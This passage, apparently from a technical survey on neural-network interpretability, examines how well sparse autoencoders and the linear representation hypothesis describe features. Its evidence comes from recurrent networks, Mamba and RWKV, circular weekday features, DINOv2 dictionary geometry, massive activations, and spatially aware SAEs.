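| Contrastive: pick the true match among decoys | Yes | Usually |
| Reward (Sokoban agent) | For choosing the move | No: 4 moves |

A genome model has four output vectors, one for each DNA base, and the differences between them span at most three dimensions. The model's predictions therefore constrain at most three dimensions of its last activation and leave thousands free. Training a model to fill in hidden parts of its input, called masked prediction, may also leave its parameters undetermined. *Masked prediction tasks* (2022) studied simple statistical models of sequences and found that whether the task determines the parameters depends heavily on the data and on what the model has to predict.

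Training on reward fits the theory worst, because it does not give the Sokoban agent a fixed set of probabilities that two agents would have to share. Leela, which learns to predict a search program's preferences, is closer to the supervised case. The theory gives less reason to expect linear features in such networks, but they may still have them. McGrath and colleagues, for example, read many chess concepts from AlphaZero with linear probes.

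### Storing order by magnitude

The clearest counterexample comes from a memory task. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), an older kind of recurrent network, to read up to nine random symbols from a set of 30 and then repeat them. After the last symbol, the network's whole memory of the sequence was a single list of between 48 and 1,024 numbers, depending on the network's size. Even the smallest networks repeated 95% of sequences without a mistake.

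The obvious way to store the sequence is to give each place its own set of directions, but 30 symbols in nine places would need 270 of them. The smallest networks used the same 30 directions for every place and recorded the place by size. A GRU has gates that control how much of each new input enters its memory. In these networks the gates closed gradually, so each symbol entered at a smaller scale than the one before. With illustrative scales of 1, 0.3 and 0.09, the sequence b, d, a becomes

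$$h = e_b + 0.3\,e_d + 0.09\,e_a$$

where $e_b$ is the direction for the symbol b. The network then recovers the sequence as follows:

1. The largest part of $h$ is b, so the network outputs b.
2. It receives b back as its next input and removes b's contribution, which leaves $0.3\,e_d + 0.09\,e_a$.
3. The largest part is now d. The network outputs d, removes it in the same way, and is left with a.

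Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation, because the network can reach each layer only after peeling off the one above. It violates the sparse-sum assumption in the same way as the example with $A$ and $B$. For the sequence b, d, b, the memory would be $1.09\,e_b + 0.3\,e_d$, because both copies of b lie along the same direction.

To test this account, the researchers edited the memory and checked whether the network repeated the edited sequence. They first looked for a separate linear subspace for each place. They learned a rotation of the memory, assigned each rotated dimension to at most one place, and swapped in the values from another sequence. They then did the same with subspaces for pairs of neighbouring symbols. Finally, they replaced one symbol with another by adding the difference between their learned directions, scaled by an amount that depended on the place.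 The table shows how often each kind of edit succeeded.

| Numbers in memory | Subspace per place | Subspace per pair | Scaled difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Larger networks thus have linear subspaces, which appear first for pairs and then, as size increases, for single places. The scaled edit also works on these networks, so its success alone does not show that a network relies on magnitude. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it works because the gates of large networks also close in order, though more sharply, and the scales can approximate this. The evidence that small networks rely on magnitude is that the scaled edit works on them and linear edits fail. Probes designed to read the whole sequence at once, even nonlinear ones, also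 failed on networks with a hidden state of 64 numbers, but a probe designed to remove one symbol at a time was right 98% of the time.

Equally small networks trained without receiving their own outputs back stored the places in linear subspaces. Without that feedback, a network cannot peel off the layers. Magnitude coding in these experiments therefore required both a shortage of dimensions and a decoding procedure that always reads the items in order. Csordás and colleagues note that magnitude coding would not work as a general memory, where a network may need any item at any time.

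A dictionary would do badly on such a memory. It might find the directions for the 30 symbols, but the atom for b would be active wherever b occurred, and only the size of its activation would hint at b's position. The dictionary could also easily miss the later symbols. In the example above, if the three directions are orthogonal, the last symbol contributes less than 1% of the squared length of $h$, so an SAE could miss it and still explain 99% of the variance.

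Csordás and colleagues suspected that transformers and state space models might also use magnitude this way, but did not test it. The survey by Lee and colleagues two years later lists the coding only for GRUs. Two later papers report related effects, but neither shows an onion representation in a large language model. In *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (2025), recurrent networks that had to remember several items in order stored them on a torus (the surface of a ring doughnut) that changed shape as the networks recalled the items. *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026) proposes that in some transformers, direction mostly guides attention while magnitude carries information such as how deeply a word is nested in a sentence's grammar. The proposal may not apply to transformers with RMSNorm, a different way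 of rescaling activations.

### Steering and probing in Mamba and RWKV

Large recurrent language models look much more like transformers. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) applied three linear methods to Mamba and RWKV. Its best comparison is between Mamba 2.8B and BTLM-3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same text.

For steering, they used multiple-choice questions about behaviours such as resisting shutdown or inventing facts. They averaged the difference in activations between answers that showed the behaviour and answers that did not, and added this vector to the residual stream. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. For some behaviours, such as flattering the user, steering had almost no effect in either model. Steering also had a smaller but more consistent effect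 on RWKV-v5 7B than on Llama 2 7B.

The tuned lens is a linear map, trained separately for each layer, that turns an intermediate activation into a prediction of the next token. In Mamba and RWKV-v4, these predictions improved steadily from layer to layer, as they do in transformers.

The probing experiment used models trained to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and incorrectly when it contained Bob. The researchers fitted probes on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes still found the correct answer on hard questions with Bob. The scores below, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, are averages over 11 tasks.

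| Probing method | Mamba 2.8B | BTLM-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Contrast-consistent search (no labels) | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Probe scores depended more on the task than on the architecture. Logistic regression probes scored 0.97 in Mamba and 0.96 in BTLM on text sentiment, but about 0.5 in both on squaring numbers.

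These results support readout and steering in recurrent language models, but they do not test the sparse sum. They also don't contradict the GRU experiments, because the probes and the lens used the residual stream, while the small GRUs stored their sequences in the recurrent state. Paulo and colleagues also steered the recurrent state. Steering it together with the residual stream had only slightly more effect than steering one of them. Adding a vector to RWKV's state could, for example, make the model write a story in French, but such a vector can work even if the state does not store each earlier word along its own direction.

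In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) later steered these models by multiplying selected activations by a constant, which improved performance by an average of 8.27% across seven models and six benchmarks. In the smallest Mamba, they amplified 668 of 768 components in one layer. This shows that the scale of activations matters in these models, but it is not evidence that particular concepts lie along directions, because the method does not add a direction.

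### Features that need several dimensions

Some features do not fit on a single line even in transformers. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, used SAEs to find circles for the days of the week and the months of the year in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. In an ideal version, day number $d$ lies at

$$\big(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7)\big)$$

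Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B represent the days of the week as points on a circle, with Sunday next to Monday. Each point has two coordinates, and neither means much alone. Moving forward two days is a rotation by two sevenths of a turn, and the models use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday.

Each day of the week can still be read out from the circle, since a straight line can separate it from the other six. But no single steering direction moves every day to the next one. The vector from Monday to Tuesday is 154 degrees from the vector from Thursday to Friday, so the two point in nearly opposite directions. Engels and colleagues therefore revise the superposition hypothesis to allow features with several dimensions.

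A dictionary can represent a circle in two ways. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls the first capture, in which a small, fixed group of atoms accounts for the whole curve. For example, the three atoms at 12, 4 and 8 on the clock face can reconstruct every point on it, using at most two at a time, although no atom stands for a day. The second is tiling, in which each atom covers a short stretch of the curve, such as one day. The paper proves that an ideal sparse decoder will capture a shape lying in $k$ dimensions if $k$ atoms span those dimensions, the reconstruction is good, and any two atoms overlap by less than $1/(2k-1)$, which is one third for a shape in a plane.

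The same paper then tested five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, using only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. The test inputs varied one concept at a time, such as temperature, colour or year, and the activations traced curves and curved surfaces. To reconstruct these shapes well, the SAEs needed many more atoms than the shapes had dimensions. The atoms' coverage overlapped, in a mixture of capture and tiling that the paper calls dilution. When the concept was the year, some atoms responded to the last digit and others to the decade.

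The SAEs thus kept the shape but split it among many atoms. Labelling those atoms one by one would make them look like unrelated features, and would not show that 1989 comes just before 1990. Comparing which atoms were often or rarely active together recovered the groups for temperature and colour, and also found an unexpected group for uncertainty in scientific measurements. Comparing the atoms' directions did not reveal which ones belonged together.

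Curved features could also explain some of the instability between training runs, because an SAE can divide a curve into segments in many equally good ways. No experiment has yet shown that curves cause the unstable atoms that Gerasimov and colleagues found in GPT-2. Fel and colleagues propose another alternative to single directions, in which concepts in DINOv2 occupy convex regions.

### Is the week a continuous circle?

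A smooth curve through seven points does not show that the network uses the space between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether it does in Llama-3.1-8B, with further tests in Mistral 7B and GPT-2 XL. They moved the activation for a weekday around the circle in equal steps at layer 2 and measured the effect of each step at layer 28. Steps near a day had little effect, while steps between days had a large one. The stable region around each day also extended inwards and outwards from the circle, so the seven regions formed spokes.

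Engels and colleagues had reported that the circle represents time continuously, with early Tuesday slightly towards Monday. Gupta and colleagues found such shifts, but none exceeded 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of a similar size. Moving the activation along the circle barely changed the hour the model predicted for an event, but moving it in a direction outside the circle's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. In tens of thousands of web page excerpts, the activations clustered near the seven days and left the gaps between them empty.

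*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* had found that the model's output changed smoothly when moving between days. The layer may explain the difference, since Gupta and colleagues also saw smoother changes when they intervened at layer 28, where they expect the activation to represent the coming output more than the day.

If the week consists of seven separate states, a dictionary with one atom per day describes it well, and the SAE's division into seven is not an error. The spokes support the idea that direction identifies the day, since the activation can grow or shrink along a spoke with little effect. But the assumption of near-orthogonality fails, because at the measured angles the directions of neighbouring days within the plane have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 to 0.7. Gupta and colleagues tested only weekdays, so years, colours and temperatures may be different.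 If the points between two years or two colours have a meaning for the network, a finite list of atoms can only approximate them.

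## Are visual features sparse and nearly orthogonal?

The weekday features that form a circle in a language model are a small group that is not nearly orthogonal. Researchers have also measured the angles between atoms across a whole dictionary for a vision network and found large overlaps. Yet editing an individual atom in a vision dictionary often has the effect expected from its label.

### Editing atoms in vision transformers

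In *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on DINOv2 and on CLIP, the network that learned to match images with captions. Each SAE had 24,576 atoms, 32 times the number of activation dimensions. They trained with an L1 penalty on 100 million image-patch activations from layer 11 of 12.

The researchers tested an atom by changing its weight and running the rest of the network. They left unchanged the part of the activation that the SAE had not reconstructed, as in the single-atom edits to robot policies.

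CLIP was tested on bird identification. A linear classifier on its output named the right species, out of 200, for 79.9% of photographs. Suppressing an atom for blue feathers in a picture of a blue jay changed the classifier's answer to Clark's nutcracker, a similar bird without the blue. Suppressing a yellow-feather atom changed the answer for a tropical kingbird to gray kingbird. Suppressing the atom for a Canada warbler's black necklace changed the answer to Wilson's warbler, which has no necklace.

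A linear classifier assigned each DINOv2 patch one of 151 labels. Suppressing a sand atom in every patch changed a beach's labels to "earth, ground" and "water", while labels elsewhere in the picture mostly stayed the same. Suppressing a car atom removed the labels for the cars in another scene, and for a van.

Stevens and colleagues conclude that the atoms are "pseudo-orthogonal", meaning independent in practice even if not at right angles. The edits are good evidence for steering but weak evidence about angles. If suppressing an atom means setting its weight to zero, a patch where the atom was already inactive does not change at this layer, whatever the angles between atoms. The rest of the beach scene would then stay the same because the sand atom was active only on sand, which is evidence of sparsity. A stricter test would subtract the same vector from every patch and measure the effect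 on every other label. The evidence also consists of selected examples found by hand, with no success rate.

CLIP had an atom for Brazil that was active on the national flag and on the patterned pavement of Copacabana, but not on Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag. The closest atom in DINOv2 responded mostly to lamps. Stevens and colleagues attribute this difference to CLIP's training on captions. Both networks are transformers, so attention can't explain the difference, but their different training images might. Dorrell's analysis of optimal dictionaries showed that a concept may be present in a network even if it has no atom of its own.

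Where an atom is active in an image can also be misleading about what it detects. Fel and colleagues found atoms in DINOv2 that are active everywhere except on a particular object, such as a rabbit, but only when that object is in the image. They could easily be mistaken for background detectors. The researchers covered random parts of the image thousands of times, recorded the atom's activity, and found that it depended most on the rabbit. They call these atoms "Elsewhere" concepts, and found them among the three most important atoms for several ImageNet classes.

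### The geometry of 32,000 atoms

Fel and colleagues also measured the angles and activity of all 32,000 atoms in their DINOv2 dictionary. They used a version of the network with 261 positions per image: 256 patches, one class token that summarises the image, and four registers, which are extra tokens where the network can store information about the whole scene.

This BatchTopK dictionary explains more than 88% of the variance with about 8 active atoms per position, which supports the sparsity condition. Few of its atoms line up with single neurons, so the dictionary does more than reproduce the individual neurons. The other findings fit the linear representation hypothesis less well.

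Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.036, and the largest overlap among all 512 million pairs of 32,000 random directions would be about 0.22. Fel and colleagues computed an arrangement of 32,000 directions in which no overlap exceeds 0.066, so a nearly orthogonal dictionary of that size is possible. The SAE did not learn such a dictionary. Its atoms started in random directions and became more aligned during training. Most pairs in the final dictionary overlap only slightly, but some atoms form tight clusters.

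A few pairs of atoms point in almost exactly opposite directions (inner product near $-1$), such as those for vertical and horizontal lines, or for white and black shirts. Like the opposite pairs in the toy model of superposition, they violate near-orthogonality as badly as possible. But an SAE needs two atoms to represent an axis with a positive and a negative end, as it did in the Sokoban agent. If each pair counts as one signed direction, they don't contradict the hypothesis.

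**Crowding.** The singular values of the dictionary show how evenly its atoms spread over the 768 dimensions. They fall off sharply, so many atoms crowd into a few dimensions while other dimensions are nearly empty. Crowding makes overlap unavoidable. For $c$ unit-length atoms confined to $r$ dimensions,

$$\frac{1}{c^2}\sum_{i,j}(a_i\cdot a_j)^2 \;\ge\; \frac1r$$

With $r = 768$, the typical overlap can be as low as 0.036, but with $r = 100$ it must be at least 0.1. The clusters and the uneven singular values are therefore partly the same finding. Atoms that serve the same task are especially closely aligned. For example, the 100 atoms most useful for estimating depth are more aligned with one another than 100 atoms chosen at random.

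Three position atoms are active across the whole dataset, with low weights. They indicate whether a patch is on the left, on the right or at the bottom of the image. They can still satisfy the formal sparsity condition, which allows up to eight active atoms at each position and doesn't limit how often each atom is active. However, they conflict with the broader idea behind sparse coding, in which each feature is absent from most inputs. There are three of them plausibly because DINOv2 represents position in a plane by its last layers, and nonnegative weights need at least three atoms to cover a plane.

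**Co-activation.** If features that occur together had similar directions, that could explain the clusters. Fel and colleagues compared how strongly each pair of atoms was active together with the inner product of their directions. The correlation was only 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variance. This removes a simple explanation for why near-orthogonality fails, though it doesn't bear directly on any of the three conditions. Even the weak correlation may come from the method, because the products of the two quantities, summed over all pairs, equal the total squared length of the reconstructions, which can't be negative.

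### How much comes from the method?

These measurements describe the SAE's atoms, which can overlap for reasons unrelated to the network's features. For example, activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and an SAE trained with a squared-error loss reduces its error most by placing extra atoms where the variation is largest. Fel and colleagues suggest this as an explanation for the crowding. Their two baselines, random directions and the nearly orthogonal arrangement, spread evenly in all directions, so neither controls for this uneven variation. A fairer baseline would be the same SAE trained on random vectors with the same variances and correlations as DINOv2's activations.

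Another possible cause is a constraint on the atoms. The dictionary comes from a method that Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Archetypal SAE* because ordinary SAEs for vision networks are unstable. They trained TopK SAEs on DINOv2 with four random seeds, matched the atoms across runs as well as possible, and found an average cosine similarity of only about 0.5. Their method requires each atom to be a weighted average of real activations, with nonnegative weights that sum to one. The atoms therefore lie in the convex hull of the data, the smallest convex shape that contains every activation. A relaxed version lets atoms move slightly outside the hull. For the 32,000-atom dictionary, Fel and colleagues approximated the hull with 128,000 cluster centres from 1.4 million images.

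The constraint makes the dictionaries more stable, but it can also make their atoms overlap. Suppose a network has two orthogonal features, both always present with strengths between 1 and 2. The convex hull of the activations is then a square with opposite corners at $(1,1)$ and $(2,2)$. Measured from the origin, no two points in the square are more than about 37 degrees apart, so any two atoms in the hull have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, although the features are orthogonal. The effect is weaker when features are often absent, because the hull then extends closer to the features' own directions. Subtracting the mean activation first would also reduce it.

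The opposite pairs show that this effect can't be extreme in DINOv2. Two points can lie in opposite directions from the origin only if the origin is between them, so the hull must contain the origin or come very close to it. This means the activations can't all lie well to one side of the origin, the way they do in the example. The constraint could still cause milder overlap, which could be measured by training an unconstrained SAE on the same activations and comparing the angles.

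### Massive activations

Dictionaries can also be distorted by massive activations, which are unusually large values that transformers often produce in a few dimensions at a few positions. In vision transformers, they appear on background patches, which the network reuses for internal computation. Registers, which are extra tokens added to the input, give the network another place to do this computation.

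*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows that massive activations can make almost all the variance lie along one direction, the first principal component. An SAE can reconstruct this component with one atom along it. It can also use two atoms 30 degrees to either side, each with a weight of 0.58, because their perpendicular parts cancel. These two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and neither needs to match a feature. TopK does not favor the single atom, but an L1 penalty does, because the two weights add up to 1.15 instead of 1.

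In GPT-2, on average, 47 of the 50 atoms that mattered most to the model's predictions had no match in an SAE trained from another seed. Adding an L1 penalty to TopK raised the share of these atoms with a match from 6.4% to 94.9%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. Another remedy is to remove the first principal component before training and add it back to the reconstruction.

Delisle and Tan also trained BatchTopK SAEs on DINOv2, with 6,144 atoms and an average of 32 active. The table compares DINOv2 with and without registers. An atom counts as matched if its cosine similarity to some atom in an SAE trained from another seed is above 0.7.

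| DINOv2 version and SAE | Variance along first component | Variance unexplained | Unexplained outside that component | Atoms matched across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No registers, ordinary SAE | 96.2% | 1.3% | 34.3% | 28.8% |
| No registers, component removed before training | 96.2% | 1.3% | 33.3% | 16.6% |
| Four registers, ordinary SAE | 4.0% | 42.8% | 44.1% | 15.9% |

Without registers, the SAE appears to explain nearly 99% of the variance, but it misses about a third of the variance outside a single direction. If that direction holds a share $w$ of the total variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained fraction of the remaining variance is about $1/(1-w)$ times the reported unexplained fraction, or about 26 times here.

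Fel and colleagues used the version with four registers, so massive activations on patches probably do not explain the geometry they found. However, their dictionary also covers the registers and the class token, which Delisle and Tan left out. Hundreds of its atoms are active only on registers, and atoms are more active on average at these five positions than on patches. Some of the clusters could therefore come from just five of the 261 positions. Repeating the measurements on a dictionary trained only on patches would show whether they do.

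The last row of the table also raises the question of how sparse visual features are. Fel and colleagues' SAE left less than 12% of the variance unexplained with eight active atoms per position. On the same type of network, Delisle and Tan's SAE left 43% unexplained with four times as many active atoms. The most likely reason is scale, since Delisle and Tan trained on patches from 512 small images and their dictionary had a fifth as many atoms. Even so, eight active atoms per position are enough only with a very large dictionary and a great deal of data.

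Removing the dominant component did not make the vision dictionaries more stable, and the share of matched atoms fell. In the language models that Delisle and Tan tested, between 44% and 68% of all atoms had a match after the same treatment. The instability in DINOv2 therefore has another cause. The small training set may contribute, but *Archetypal SAE* found similar instability with far more data.

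### Language models have dense and opposite atoms too

Most of these departures from the ideal also appear in language models. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studied atoms active on more than 10% of tokens, mainly in Gemma 2 2B. Most atoms active on more than 30% of tokens come in nearly opposite pairs. The same pattern appears in GPT-2 and with both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

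To test whether the SAE itself creates dense atoms, Sun and colleagues removed the subspace these atoms span from one layer's activations and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE learned far fewer dense atoms. Removing the subspace of an equal number of ordinary atoms did not have this effect, and training for longer did not make dense atoms disappear. Dense atoms therefore depend on something in a particular part of the network's activation space. That could still be a direction with very high variance instead of a feature, and some dense atoms do lie almost entirely along the leading principal components.

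Other dense atoms have recognisable roles. As in DINOv2, some track position, such as the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or the whole text. A language model needs this information at every token, for example to predict when a sentence will end. Others affect how confident the model is. Removing one pair of these atoms in the last layers changed how widely the model spread probability over possible next tokens. The effect shrank when the researchers froze the step that rescales the activations, which suggests the model uses the pair's direction to control their scale.

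A third group, in the middle layers, is harder to reconcile with fixed features. In one text, a pair of opposite atoms separated facts about casinos from the search for a buyer, and in another it separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues steered the model along such pairs and asked another language model which side each continuation resembled. For the pairs that worked best, at most about 5% of continuations were unclear when the examples of each side came from the same text, compared with 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. These atoms may be temporary labels for whatever the text is discussing, or they may stand for something general that nobody has recognised.

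Overlapping atoms are common in language models as well, where published SAEs often exceed the limit that Lee and colleagues calculated. For $c$ atoms in $d$ dimensions, the limit is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{20\ln c}{d}}$$

For the DINOv2 dictionary this is 0.52, so a single pair of opposite atoms would exceed it. Comparing the whole distribution of overlaps, as Fel and colleagues did, is therefore more informative than comparing only the largest. Nobody has made that comparison for a vision and a language transformer with the same SAE, so it is unclear whether visual features are more clustered, although dense, opposite and strongly overlapping atoms are not unique to images.

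### Mixtures of landmarks

Fel and colleagues propose that DINOv2 represents concepts as points and the regions between them instead of directions. They call these points archetypes. A patch of rabbit fur might combine a position among animals close to "rabbit", a position among colours close to "brown", and a position among textures close to "fluffy". In each group, the network mixes a few archetypes using nonnegative weights that sum to one. The activation is the sum of the mixtures:

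$$h = \sum_{i\in S}\sum_j z_{ij}\,a_{ij}, \qquad z_{ij}\ge 0,\quad \sum_j z_{ij}=1$$

Here $S$ is the small set of groups in use, and $a_{ij}$ is archetype $j$ of group $i$. All mixtures of one group's archetypes fill a convex shape with flat sides. The Minkowski sum of several such shapes is the set of all sums that take one point from each, which gives the Minkowski representation hypothesis its name.

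Attention produces this kind of geometry:

1. An attention head assigns a weight to every position it looks at. The weights come from a softmax, so they are positive and sum to one.
2. The head's output is the weighted average of one vector per position, called a value vector. It therefore lies in the convex hull of the value vectors.
3. A linear map then carries the output into the residual stream. This can stretch or rotate the hull, but the result is still convex.
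4. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, which gives a Minkowski sum.

For example, suppose one head mixes the points $(0,0)$ and $(2,0)$, and another mixes $(0,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each head alone can produce any point on a line segment, and together they can produce any point in a 2-by-1 rectangle.

This proof does not fully establish the hypothesis. The hypothesis requires a fixed list of archetypes, but the value vectors depend on the image, so the shapes change from one image to the next. Every head contributes to every output, so attention does not explain why only a few groups would be used. The residual stream also contains the output of feedforward layers, which the proof does not cover.

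A mixture of archetypes is also a weighted sum of vectors with nonnegative weights. If few archetypes are active, an SAE can reconstruct the mixture well, so good reconstruction doesn't distinguish the two hypotheses. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a feature's weight can grow without limit and need not affect the others, whereas in a mixture, increasing one archetype's weight reduces the total weight of the others in its group. The archetypes also need not be nearly orthogonal, which would explain the clusters.

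Steering should also work differently under the two hypotheses. If "brown" is a direction, adding more of it should keep making the patch browner. If it is an archetype, the effect should grow until the colour part of the activation reaches that point, then stop or reverse as the activation leaves the region the network uses. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why strong steering often fails, but they report no steering experiment. The effect could also be limited for other reasons, for instance because later layers can't process unusually large activations. A sharper test would steer several activations that start at different distances from the archetype. If the archetype hypothesis is right, the effect should peak at the same endpoint each time, even though the amount of steering needed to get there varies.

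The paper offers three pieces of preliminary evidence, and each has a simpler possible explanation:

- Mixtures of only 10 archetypes per image reconstructed the activations better than the SAE did. But these archetypes come from the image being reconstructed, while the SAE has one dictionary for all images. Mixtures of 10 points also lie in a flat space of nine dimensions, and principal component analysis finds the best such space. The result shows that the patches of one image vary in few dimensions, which is also true of many shapes that are not mixtures.
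- A straight line between two activations soon moves away from the data, while a path through neighbouring activations stays close. The path stays close by construction, because it steps from one real activation to the next. A Minkowski sum of convex shapes is itself convex, so the straight line should stay inside it too. Fel and colleagues allow different inputs to use different groups, which would leave gaps, but a curved surface would give the same result.
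- After sorting, the archetypes fell into blocks that tend to be active together, as the groups would predict. Sorting by similarity tends to make blocks visible even when the structure is weak. The SAE's atoms showed no clear blocks.

Even if the hypothesis is correct, activations from one layer aren't enough to identify the groups. For example, a 2-by-1 rectangle is the sum of a horizontal segment of length 2 and a vertical segment of length 1, but it is also the sum of two horizontal segments of length 1 and the same vertical segment. Fel and colleagues therefore recommend using the attention weights and earlier layers, which record how the network built each activation. They present their hypothesis as a refinement of the linear representation hypothesis and do not claim that their results contradict the linear one.

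The argument mostly doesn't apply to models without attention. A convolutional filter can have negative weights, and its weights need not sum to one, so its output can lie far outside the convex hull of its inputs. A GRU mixes its old memory with new input using weights that sum to one, but it uses a separate pair of weights for each number in the memory, so the result need not lie on the line segment between the two vectors.

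Archetypes could also come from the training objective, which does not depend on the architecture. DINOv2 learned by matching its outputs to two sets of about 128,000 learned prototypes, using a softmax over each set. This could encourage the network to place activations between landmarks, and a convolutional network trained in the same way might do the same. *Archetypal SAE* found that SAEs balance sparsity and reconstruction better than classical methods do, both on ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, and on three vision transformers, but this result does not show how the atoms are arranged.

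If attention produces this geometry, it should also appear in language models. Fel and colleagues cite Park and colleagues, who found categories arranged as the corners of convex shapes in language models. If the prototypes produce it, it should be stronger in DINOv2 than in CLIP, which has no prototypes. Training a transformer and a convolutional network on the same images, each with and without prototypes, would separate the two explanations.

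## Are neighbouring positions independent?

The angles between DINOv2's atoms concern how a dictionary describes a single patch. An ordinary SAE also assumes that the patches of an image, like the tokens of a text, are independent.

### The prior behind the loss

Write $h_i$ for the activation at position $i$ and $z_i$ for its code. Over one image or text, an SAE with an L1 penalty minimises

$$\sum_i \lVert h_i-\hat h_i\rVert_2^2 \;+\; \lambda\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert_1$$

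Suppose each activation equals its reconstruction plus Gaussian noise. By Bayes' rule, the most probable codes are then the ones that minimise the squared error minus the logarithm of the codes' prior probability, up to a constant that $\lambda$ can absorb. The penalty stands where the negative log prior would, so the prior must be

$$p(z_1,\dots,z_n)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\lambda\sum_i\lVert z_i\rVert_1\Big)=\prod_i \exp\big(-\lambda\lVert z_i\rVert_1\big)$$

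If a joint probability factors into one term per position, the positions are independent. TopK also applies its limit on active features to each position separately, and BatchTopK shares its limit across a batch regardless of which positions are neighbours.

In an image of two by two patches, with sky in the top row and grass in the bottom row, the patches might contribute 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 to the loss, for a total of 1.0. Swapping the two right-hand patches produces a checkerboard of sky and grass, but the total is still 1.0 because each patch keeps its activation and its code. A term that compared neighbours would change. If the code for each sky patch is a single atom with weight 1, and the code for each grass patch is a different atom with weight 1, then the codes for sky and grass are a squared distance of 2 apart. The original image has two neighbouring pairs of sky and grass and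 the checkerboard has four, so the summed squared distance rises from 4 to 8.

Even under an independence prior, two patches with nearly the same activation will usually get similar codes, because the SAE must reconstruct both accurately. The prior matters when several codes fit about equally well. If an atom for grass and an atom for green texture reconstruct a lawn equally well, an SAE can use one on some patches and the other on the rest without increasing its loss. Mencattini and colleagues call the result fragmentation. The atom that nominally detects an object is inactive on some of the object's patches, and other atoms activate there instead.

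### Neighbouring patches in DINOv2

Mencattini and colleagues tested whether patches are independent in DINOv2. They measured how much of a patch's activation its neighbours could explain, and how much the same number of random patches from the same image could explain. The neighbours explained more. The random patches account for whatever the whole image shares, such as being a beach scene, so the difference must come from the layout. Nearby patches were also more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

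Some of this similarity may reflect position rather than content. When the researchers averaged the activations at each grid position over many images, the averages still resembled the grid. Neighbours are therefore somewhat alike even when nothing in the picture connects them. Whether the similarity comes from position or content, the activations are not independent.

### A code in two parts

The proposed remedy, SPATIAL-SAE, splits each patch's code into a smooth part $s_i$, shared with its neighbours, and a local remainder $r_i$. The encoder works in three steps:

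1. An attention layer combines the activations of the 12 nearest patches into the smooth code, without using the patch's own activation.
2. The model subtracts what the smooth code reconstructs from the patch's activation.
3. A second encoder turns what is left into the local code.

Training adds a penalty to the usual loss, where $i\sim j$ runs over pairs of neighbours:

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Big[\sum_{i\sim j}\lVert s_i-s_j\rVert^2\;+\;\kappa\sum_i\lVert r_i\rVert^2-\sum_{i\sim j}\lVert r_i-r_j\rVert^2\Big]$$

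The first term makes neighbouring smooth codes more similar. The last term rewards contrast between neighbouring local codes, and $\kappa$ is just large enough to stop the model from lowering its loss without limit by making the local codes larger. In a picture of a thin pole in front of a wall, the smooth code should represent the wall on every patch, and the local code should add the pole where it appears.

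Mencattini and colleagues first tested SPATIAL-SAE on artificial images with 256 known concepts. They varied the shapes of the concepts in 60 ways and used five random seeds for each, which gave 300 comparisons per SAE type. SPATIAL-SAE matched the true concepts better than an ordinary SAE in all 300 comparisons for both TopK and BatchTopK, 296 for JumpReLU and 257 for ReLU, an average of 288 across the four types.

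The neighbour penalty helps, but most of the 288 wins could come from extra information. SPATIAL-SAE received the smooth and local parts of each activation separately in these tests, while the ordinary SAE received only their sum. In a related set of 159 configurations with TopK, a two-part model with the same access but no neighbour penalty already beat the ordinary SAE 99% of the time. Adding a weak penalty improved the match further in 96% of configurations, and a penalty ten times as strong did so in 64%. A lesser problem is that the test data were close to the prior that the method assumes, though not drawn from it exactly. The researchers made the smooth concepts by diffusing random noise across the grid, and they confined each local concept to alternating squares, which is the kind of contrast the penalty rewards.

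On real DINOv2 activations, the method had to infer both parts itself. The researchers used photographs with a label for every pixel, such as "wall" or "car". For each label, they found the atom whose active patches best matched the labelled region and expressed its F1 score as a percentage of a linear probe's. The table shows the results for dictionaries of 3,072 atoms with about 16 active per patch.

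| SAE type | Variance explained, ordinary | Variance explained, SPATIAL-SAE | Concept match, ordinary | Concept match, SPATIAL-SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 70.4% | 52.4% | 57.5% | 65.4% |
| BatchTopK | 69.2% | 52.4% | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| ReLU | 53.7% | 39.1% | 50.5% | 55.5% |
| JumpReLU | 52.2% | 41.4% | 52.1% | 56.7% |

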